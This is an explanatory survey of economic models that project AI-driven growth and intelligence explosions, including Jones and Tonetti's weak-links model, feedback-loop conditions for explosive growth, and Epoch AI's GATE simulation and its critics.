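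The weakest part of the accounting is the automation rate, which no statistical agency measures. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that looks up sources and writes reports. For car making, for example, they had it list 100 essential tasks that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimate, decade by decade, how far the industry had automated each one. For private business as a whole, this method gives an average of 33 percent of tasks automated in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

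If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT estimated, the main finding for private business disappears. The baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 percent a year, and machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Nearly all TFP growth would then come from people getting better at their work and from general efficiency. In software, the minimum estimate becomes negative. Changing σ affects the results less. With σ at 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would still have reduced TFP growth by at least 57 percent. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

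The estimates could plausibly be off by a factor of two. Deciding whether a shop in 1957 had automated 10 or 30 percent of "stock control" takes judgement, and a language model has no better records of it than a historian does. Repeating the exercise with different models and with human experts would show how much the answers vary. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine their instructions and run them many times.

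### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. New ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. Because research uses the same goods and services as everything else, automating production also automates research. New ideas therefore raise output, and higher output funds more research.

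The simulations cover three possibilities because nobody knows whether machines will eventually do every task. Under full automation, machines can do even the last task, though poorly, and firms automate it once wages are high enough. Under incomplete automation, people always do 3 percent of tasks. In the baseline case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

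Jones and Tonetti run each possibility at two speeds. In "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", machines start out improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in private business. In "A.I. as a break with the past", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. People improve by 0.5 percent a year in both, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

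| Tasks that machines eventually do | AI continues the past | Whole economy improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| All | growth explodes, more than 75 years from now | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| All but a share that keeps shrinking | growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| 97% | growth rises for decades, then falls to 0.5% a year | growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

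If AI continues the past pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. The three possibilities produce almost the same path for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth data during that time which of them is true. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, Balsinde (2026) reports that income under full automation would become infinite in about two centuries.

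The scenarios differ most in who eventually receives the income. Under full automation, all of it goes to the owners of capital. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, all of it eventually goes to workers, because machines make everything else almost free. In the baseline case, capital's share stays near 36 percent. Labour's long-run share therefore depends heavily on whether machines can eventually do the last few percent of tasks.

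If the whole economy improves like computers, growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income per person in 2040 is 2.4 times what steady growth would have produced. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, which the United States has not sustained since, so the dates are better read as years after the acceleration begins than as calendar years.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect a mixture. Critics such as Bayesian Investor, who expects capable general-purpose robots by around 2030, think machines will take over tasks faster than in either extreme.

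### Why the acceleration is slow

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number called Φ (phi). Suppose output rises by 1 percent. The extra output pays for more research, which eventually leads to new ideas and better machines, and these raise output by another Φ percent. If Φ is above one, each round is larger than the one before and growth explodes. If it is below one, the rounds get smaller, and in the baseline case growth settles at a steady rate:

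long-run growth of income per person = population growth × Φ ÷ (1−Φ)

If AI continues past trends, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent a year, long-run growth is then 19 percent a year, about the rate that Korinek and Suh obtain after full automation. Their economy reaches that rate in 5 or 20 years, while Jones and Tonetti's takes far longer than a human lifetime, so much of the disagreement between the two models is about how long the rise in growth takes.

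The 19 percent figure deserves little confidence, because the formula is extremely sensitive to Φ when Φ is close to one. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and 0.8 only 4 percent. Φ also depends on the automation rate that ChatGPT estimated. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as human improvement plus the automation rate divided by 1−σ, all divided by the growth of total output. For private business, that is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or roughly one. Halving the automation rate alone would lower Φ to about 0.6 and long-run growth to between 1 and 2 percent, so the economy would never accelerate much.

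When the whole economy improves like computers, Φ is 2.06, well into the explosive range. A simple equation with the same Φ and the same initial growth reaches infinity in a little over 20 years. The full model takes about 40 years, because the remaining weak links limit output until machines take them over.

The slow acceleration in the first simulation appears in every version, though its size has changed. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, people in 2060 were 19 percent richer than they would be with constant growth, compared with 13 percent in March and 15 percent in Jones's slides for a May talk. The faster simulation has changed more. Growth in 2040 is 13 percent on the same slides, up from just under 10 percent in March. In January, the gap between machines and people was still at least 5 points a year in every industry, and freezing automation eliminated essentially all TFP growth.

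### Large effects that take decades

Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His essay describes two extremes for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI greatly accelerates growth, and in the other, it merely keeps growth at 2 percent. He expects the outcome to fall between them. Growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, according to the Chinese translation by 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*. The translation includes a disclosure that Jones, on leave from Stanford, has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026. Anthropic approached him about the job after he had finished the essay.

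He uses self-driving cars to show how long the last weak links can take to automate. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. Moll and Imas (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the near term in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, which is still at least twice the historical rate.

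Weak links delay the benefits of AI but could make its harms arrive sooner. AI has to improve almost every link to make the economy much richer, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Jones mentions a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could happen long before AI has much effect on GDP.

Jones's slides from May include a rough estimate of what it would be worth paying to prevent a catastrophe. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. The estimate leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk, and Jones calls it incomplete. He considers $100 billion a year, or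 a third of 1 percent of US GDP, easy to justify.

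## Growth driven by machines that do research and work

Weak links hold growth back only as long as some essential work needs people. Trammell and Korinek also study economies without that limit. They find that automating the production of goods and services is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if machines never do research, because an economy can then expand its workforce by building more machines.

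### When an economy can build its workers

Today an economy can produce more machines by investing, but not more people. A firm that buys a second excavator for the same driver gains little from it. If population and technology stayed constant, each extra machine would add less output than the one before, until investment only replaced the machines that wore out.

If a machine can do the driver's job too, the second excavator is worth as much as the first. Output is then proportional to capital:

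Y = A × K

growth rate of Y = s × A − d

Here K is the amount of capital and A is what each unit of it produces in a year. The economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its capital wears out each year. Suppose a robot that costs $100,000 produces goods worth $50,000 a year, the economy invests 40 percent of its output, and 5 percent of robots wear out each year. Growth is then 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 percent a year, without any new inventions. If the economy invests only 20 percent, growth falls to 5 percent, and if each robot also produces only half as much, growth is zero. Fast growth therefore requires robots that are cheap compared with what they produce, as well as able to do every job.

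If engineers keep improving the robots, A rises and so does the growth rate. This growth is explosive, although output remains finite at every date.

Scarce natural resources could slow this growth. Trammell and Korinek report that payments for natural resources make up less than 5 percent of income and that this share is not rising noticeably. If it stayed at 5 percent under full automation, capital's share would rise from 33 to 95 percent. Long-run growth in this version equals TFP growth divided by one minus capital's share, so TFP growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent. The 20 percent figure is close to the 18 percent that Korinek and Suh obtain. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight brings to the Earth's surface, but if energy use grew by 20 percent a year along with output, it would equal all of that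 energy in less than 50 years.

Workers may gain little from such growth. If a robot is a perfect substitute for a person, more robots do not make the person's work more valuable, and wages stagnate. Wages can even fall if firms invest in robots instead of tools for people, or if land becomes scarce. But wages rise quickly if machines remain even slightly imperfect substitutes for people and resources are not a constraint.

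Growth that feeds on itself has a partial precedent in history. For most of the past million years, higher output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. The economist Michael Kremer used this loop to explain why population growth accelerated over that period. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, but machines that can do people's work would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more machines.

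### Why self-improvement can fizzle out

Machines that do research could create a faster feedback loop by improving themselves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine much more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

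Suppose AI does all the research on its own software. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. Progress then speeds up if the returns to research are above 1 and slows if they are below 1. These returns, called r in this literature, are the ratio λ/β from the idea production function. Maintaining the same rate of progress after that doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. If r is 0.5, that is four times as much, but the AI can do only twice as much, so progress slows. If r is 2, it is only about 1.4 times as much, so progress speeds up.

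Trammell and Korinek find that if r is one-third, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, automating research would not cause a growth explosion as long as production still needs people. If the population grows 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of a percent to half a percent a year.

There could still be a temporary burst of progress. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Even a temporary burst could have permanent effects if these researchers worked out how to automate production.

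The returns to research could also be higher for machines than for people. As research has expanded, it has drawn in less able researchers, whereas an AI company can run many copies of its best model. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that r would be about three-fifths without this decline in average ability. AI researchers could also share what they know far more quickly than people can. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. Some discoveries come from using a technology, so they depend on the size of the economy rather than the number of researchers. Faster progress may also discourage investment in research, since each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it.

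### Adding the feedback loops together

Several loops that would each fizzle out alone can produce an explosion together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a paper that Korinek co-wrote, model an economy that produces goods and does three kinds of research: on software, on computer chips and on technology in general. Growth becomes explosive if

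fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

- **fY, fS, fH and fA** are the shares of people's work that AI has taken over in production, software research, hardware research (chips) and general research.
- **rS, rH and rA** are the returns to the three kinds of research.
- **α** is capital's share of income, so 1−α is the labour share.

The condition is easiest to understand by counting AI workers. Their number depends on how much computing equipment the economy owns, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. If the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent, software research grows by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS·rS percent more efficient. Chips improve by fH·rH percent in the same way. Output rises by fY percent because AI does part of the work in production, so the economy can buy fY percent more equipment. General research raises productivity by fA·rA percent,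 and dividing this by 1−α adds the effect of the extra investment that higher productivity brings.

The sum is therefore the further percentage increase in AI workers caused by an initial 1 percent increase, and it plays the same role as Φ in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5 and rA at 0.32, with a labour share of 0.6. They base the value of 5 on the history of Moore's Law, in which chips improved five times as fast as the number of chip researchers grew. The table shows what each loop contributes in three cases.

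| Loop | AI does all software research only | AI does 13% of the work everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 0 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.33 |

Fully automating software research alone exactly reaches the threshold, where progress continues at a constant rate. Automating slightly over 13 percent of work everywhere also just reaches it. In the third case, the sum is well above one, and Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

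If the workforce is fully automated (fY is 1) but AI does no research, the sum in the condition is 1, which matches the steady growth of the robot economy. Adding any automated research raises the sum above the threshold, however quickly ideas become harder to find.

Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the sum when AI does 13 percent of the work everywhere. The condition implies that automating a fifth of chip research would cause an explosion even with no other automation. This is hard to believe, and Trammell and Korinek give a reason to doubt the value of 5 for rH, which is correct only if chip research has not benefited from advances in other industries. If half the progress in chips came from elsewhere, rH would be 2.5. AI would then have to do 20 percent of the work everywhere to reach the threshold, and the sum in the third case would be 1.20.

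### What the condition leaves out

The condition shows whether growth will accelerate, but not when, because it ignores how long each loop takes. Better software can be used almost immediately, while better chips may need a new factory. The six years come from the simulation, which also needs a starting speed for each kind of progress. They don't include the time it takes to automate software research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness to a simpler software model, because a model without it gives a single date and no indication of how wrong that date might be.

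Computing power for training new AI models is also missing from the condition. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a training run can take three months or more. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and it is unclear how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, produced estimates ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. The answer depends largely on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow this way. If small experiments can show what will work at large scale, computing power is much less of a constraint.

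The baseline's most important simplification is setting σ at 1, which means no task is a weak link in the sense of Jones and Tonetti. Automating just 5 percent of production can therefore matter. A thousandfold increase in the work that AI does on tasks worth 5 percent of spending raises output by 41 percent, whereas with σ at 0.5 the gain could never exceed about 5 percent. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

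### How uncertain the software estimate is

Software research alone is at the threshold only because rS is about 1, and published estimates of rS fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) compares several of these estimates with a new one. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess, and Ho and Parker Whitfill studied other kinds of AI. The table lists their results with the figures for chips and the whole economy.

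| What the research improves | Returns to research (r) | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | about 0.33 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chips | about 5 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Cost of running AI on a fixed task | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

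With the chess estimate, a loop consisting only of software research dies out. The combined loop is less sensitive to this estimate. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, the sum would still be 1.16, and it would stay above one as long as rS was at least 0.68.

Chan and colleagues, who include Korinek and Davidson as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's higher estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

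At the top of that range, where r is 1.9, the same equation implies that software must become at least 130 times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. At the bottom, where r is 1.2, software must become at least a million times as efficient, which takes almost three times as long from the same starting speed. A limit on software efficiency would therefore be much more likely to stop the acceleration if r is 1.2.

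All these estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Efficiency and staff at AI companies have each grown about 2.4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, and Tadepalli's figure divides the first growth rate by the second. But the companies' computing power grew over the same period. If some of the progress came from more computers for experiments, the return to research labour alone is lower than this figure.

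Tadepalli's main objection is to using a single number for AI progress at all. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli instead separates **capability**, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from **efficiency**, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion in software requires both to improve quickly:

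efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) percent. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks hold back research. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover more tasks. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is closer to one, because the remaining human tasks then hold back research less.

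Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.61, the return for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency, shown in the table, is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

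In 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, both returns exceeded one. Tadepalli stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. A firmer result is that the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who rebuilt older AI systems with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but most of it came from changes whose benefits grow with computing power. Only a 2.6-fold gain, about 9 percent a year, was independent of scale. With that figure, the return for efficiency would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07. This is a serious objection to an explosion from software alone, which by definition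 must happen without more computing power. It is a weaker objection to Davidson and colleagues' wider loop, where better chips and higher output would supply some of the computing power needed.

### How long each round takes

In the equations behind these thresholds, every improvement usually feeds back into research immediately. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the **generation time** and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

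Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the system's current ability. If ability improved continuously at that rate, it would become infinite by the time the first generation was due to finish. With separate generations of fixed length, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The growth rate keeps rising, but ability is still finite after every generation, however much each one adds.

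A singularity requires generations to shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers run on the computers they improve, each doubling of computer speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so the total never exceeds four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements to make that way. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

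Ord considers it plausible that growth will instead speed up as AI takes over research from people, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time can fall no further, and eventually slow as AI approaches some limit. If so, the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, like the infinite incomes in Jones and Tonetti's, should not be read as a literal forecast. The transition could still be fast, because an economy could change completely within a few generations like those in the example.

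The models may also understate how fast AI could improve, since most of them measure efficiency rather than intelligence. An AI that could make its successors smarter as well as more efficient would have more ways to speed up research. But measures of capability can exaggerate progress. An AI that did one kind of computer task with perfect reliability could have an infinite time horizon on METR's measure, which Tadepalli uses, even if it lacked creativity or learned slowly from experience.

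### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI currently speeds up its own development, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. For AI progress to accelerate without more people or computing power, each one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. This suggests that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the gain per point has been rising.

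The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI's share of the work is also changing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

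The speed of AI progress is an unreliable measure of the loop's strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above one when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round and below one when it leads to a smaller one. Progress can be fast while the number is below one, for example because human researchers are very productive, and the number can rise above one before any acceleration is visible.

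Even a strong loop in AI research might do little for the rest of the economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code run faster, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI can practise narrow skills quickly because a computer can score the results, but learning to run a hospital well depends on much slower feedback from the real world. In Davidson and colleagues' model, fS could then approach 1 while the other three shares stayed close to zero, and the sum would remain near the threshold instead of reaching 1.33.

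## Simulations that start from computing power

Applying Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth requires knowing how much of the work AI has already taken over. Tom Davidson's earlier model calculates this from the computing power that goes into AI, so the timeline is one of its results. He published the model in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*.

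The model starts from an estimate of how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do every task. Davidson's median is 10^36 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. AI would need less computing power to start having a large effect on the economy, and Davidson calls the difference between the two amounts the **FLOP gap**. Suppose the second amount is 10,000 times smaller than the first. If computing power grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years, and if it grows threefold, a little over eight. Investment rises as AI becomes more useful, which shortens the transition.

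Epoch AI's *GATE* builds on this approach and adds a full model of saving and production. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics. The best-known climate example, William Nordhaus's DICE, links a model of the economy to a model of the climate. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces production. GATE links the economy to AI development in the same way, but its feedback loop speeds up growth.

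### From investment to computing power

At the start of 2025, a dollar's worth of AI chips in GATE performs about 10^18 operations a year. This figure is based on Nvidia's H100, which cost around $40,000 and performs 10^15 operations a second. The model economy can raise its effective compute by buying more chips, designing better ones or improving the algorithms that run on them. Better algorithms get more out of every chip already in use, but better chip designs help only once firms install the new chips. About 30 percent of the installed chips wear out each year.

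Chips and software both improve according to a version of the idea production function in which research is measured by spending. The exponent on spending, λ, is 0.14, so spending ten times as much makes progress only 38 percent faster. Chip efficiency initially grows by 27.5 percent a year and software efficiency by 70 percent. Growth then slows as each approaches a ceiling, which is 100,000 times the starting level for chips and 10,000 times for software.

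Expanding the supply of chips quickly is expensive because chip factories take about two years to build and need specialised machines. GATE represents this with an **adjustment cost**, which rises steeply with the speed of expansion. If all the AI chips in use would cost $1 trillion at ordinary prices, then under the default settings, expanding the stock by 50% within a year costs $1.9 trillion instead of $0.5 trillion, and doubling it costs $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Anyone who expects to need many chips later therefore has a strong reason to start buying early.

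### From computing power to automation

AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start of the simulation. That share stays constant until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 FLOP. With the default settings, the threshold is about 10^30.6 FLOP, and each tenfold increase beyond it automates another 15 percent of tasks. The 10^36.5 figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to train transformative AI, which used comparisons with the human brain and evolution.

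A single training run does not have to be that large, because an AI can also do better by computing for longer on each task. In GATE, computing 100 times as much on a task makes up for a training run one-tenth the size. At most, this makes a training run equivalent to one about 300 times as large. An AI can then reach the threshold with a run of a little over 10^28 FLOP, about 230 times as large as the one that trained Google's Gemini Ultra, the biggest at the start of the simulation.

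GATE assumes that the world's computers can initially devote 10^28 operations a year to running AI. If those computers were used only to train a single AI model, they could reach the threshold in little more than a year, even without new chips or better algorithms. This helps explain why growth in GATE accelerates so early.

The remaining computing power runs **digital workers**, the model's term for AI that does the work of one person at a given task. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, a figure based on software that reads printed characters. The hardest task takes 10^24, somewhat more than one estimate for the human brain. The initial supply of computing power could therefore run ten trillion digital workers at the easiest task but only 10,000 at the hardest.

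Epoch AI considers the settings in the first four rows of the table the most important in the model.

| Setting | Default | Range considered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Part of the distance to full automation over which the share of automated tasks rises | 55% | 40 to 80% | weak evidence on what current AI can automate |
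| Returns to chip research | 5.2 | 4.3 to 7.1 | Davidson's estimate from chips of 2006 to 2022 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | 0.5 to 3 | studies of several kinds of software |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 | estimates for capital and labour |
| Steepness of chip adjustment costs (exponent) | 4 | 3 to 5 | assumed to be steeper than for other capital |

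The second row measures distance in factors of ten. The first row covers a 100-million-fold range, so the model by itself can hardly narrow down the date of full automation.

The returns to research are also less settled than the table suggests. The documentation applies returns of 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for software directly to research spending. The appendix of the *GATE* paper derives these figures from the effect of additional researchers, then lowers λ because research increases less than proportionally with spending. Since it leaves the other exponent unchanged, the returns to spending fall to about 1.8 for chips and 0.44 for software, putting software below the threshold of 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration.

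### From automation to output

GATE combines all tasks with the CES formula, then combines the result with ordinary capital:

output = constant × (combined tasks)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

The constant stands for all non-AI technology, which never improves in the model. Digital workers are perfect substitutes for people within a task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, about twice Jones and Tonetti's value.

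The value of 0.61 is probably too high, because Epoch AI based it on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole, which is higher than the elasticity between tasks.

The next table shows the most that output could rise above its starting level if every automated task had unlimited digital workers and the amount of ordinary capital stayed the same.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.61, displaced workers change tasks | σ = 0.61, displaced workers stop working | σ = 0.3, displaced workers change tasks |
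|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 6.1 times | 3.0 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 38 times | 9.0 times | 7.7 times |

These are gains in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. If automating half of all tasks takes five years, the 2.6-fold gain amounts to 21 percent growth a year. If it takes twenty years, growth is 5 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, the two rates are 12 and 3 percent. Slower automation thus lowers growth more than stronger weak links do. GATE predicts much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti partly because its automation is much faster.

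### The default run

GATE models investment with a **social planner**, an imaginary decision-maker who divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. The planner tries to make people as well off as possible over time, valuing benefits a year from now 5 percent less than the same benefits today.

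By default, the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows that AI will eventually do every task and how much computing power this will take. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward is very valuable. The planner therefore starts investing immediately, long before AI produces much.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), both developers of the model, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. World growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which they call "extremely unlikely". Growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when AI can do 50 to 70 percent. The figure of about 30 percent a year by 2035 that people quote for GATE is consistent with this, but Epoch AI's written accounts tie that rate to a level of automation, not to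 a year. When it launched GATE, Epoch AI described growth during the transition as 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or 6 to 60 percent a year.

Epoch AI added three optional features to make the results less extreme:

- **Lower returns to research.** The planner underestimates the benefit of research, much as a company ignores benefits that go to its competitors.
- **Uncertainty about automation.** The planner thinks that AI may never be able to do more than a certain share of tasks.
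- **No change of job.** People whose task AI takes over never work at another one.

With all three turned on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, which matches the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century. Growth still exceeds 30 percent a year near full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that bottlenecks slow growth less than they had expected.

Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, economists at Chapman University and Boston University, tried other settings for their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Lowering the 55 percent in the second row of the settings table to 40 delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic settings that Epoch AI's website allowed, Benzell still got 10 percent growth in 2030. He objected that a useful model should also be able to produce a future without an AI boom.

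### The investment that did not happen

World output grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, and growth in 2026 has also stayed far below 10 percent. To reach 23 percent in 2027, growth would have to accelerate very sharply. Actual investment is even further from the default run. The world saves about 27 percent of its output each year, and the planner's $25 trillion would take most of that. Major AI companies spent roughly $200 billion in 2024. Their spending has risen quickly since, but even $1 trillion a year would be only 4 percent of the planner's figure.

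Epoch AI points out that the planner chooses the best possible investments, so the early years need not match reality. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest that investors might hold back for reasons such as future regulation, high taxes on AI profits, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and a tendency to assume that life will go on as normal, but they say they do not know the main cause.

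A simpler explanation is that investors know much less than the planner. Potlogea and Ho tested this by having the planner assume a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and by lowering the returns to research. AI investment in the first year fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. But the planner in this test is unsure only about whether automation will stop early, and still knows how much computing power each further task requires. Real investors don't know this, and Epoch AI's own estimates of the computing power needed for full automation span eight orders of magnitude. The test therefore leaves out much of the risk that investors face.

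Investors also compete, while the model's planner coordinates everything. Benzell suggests dividing the computing power for training by five, because several leading companies each train similar models. This might delay automation by only about a year, since computing power grows fast. The economist Ben Golub notes in a review published by Epoch AI that companies could also invest too much, because they do not pay for the risks that AI imposes on others and may spend heavily to win a monopoly. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies to the model to study both problems.

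Benzell's preferred solution is to let users set the saving rate. The rate could change because at full automation all income goes to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers, and because governments can run deficits. Letting users set the rate would also make the model easier to test, since they could enter actual investment and check whether the other parts of the model predict the right amount of computing power, automation and growth. The default run cannot be used for this test because the investment in it never happened.

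### What economists think is missing

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of more than 20 percent world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after reading the GATE paper. Their main reason is that so much work is physical. They take remote jobs to be about a quarter of all work, and even if AI could do all of them tomorrow, firms would have to automate nearly all of that work to get close to 20 percent growth. Miners who dig by hand would not become more productive in two years. GATE does not distinguish between office work and mining, and its digital workers need no robots to do either. Fradkin compares building the robots that physical work would require to electrifying the world's cars, which is far from complete.

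Epoch AI accepts this criticism. When it launched *GATE*, it said that AI would probably need robots and other equipment, and that leaving them out leads to unrealistic results such as the planner's immediate investment.

GATE may be too pessimistic in another respect, because AI in the model never invents anything except better chips and algorithms. It cannot even help a warehouse use less heating, an example from Fradkin. According to the paper, if AI could improve technology in general, growth would become infinite in a finite time under many settings, and the model could not be solved in its present form. It is therefore hard to say whether GATE overestimates or underestimates growth overall. But the lack of robots matters most in the first years, and new inventions would take time to spread, so the near-term results are more likely to be too high.

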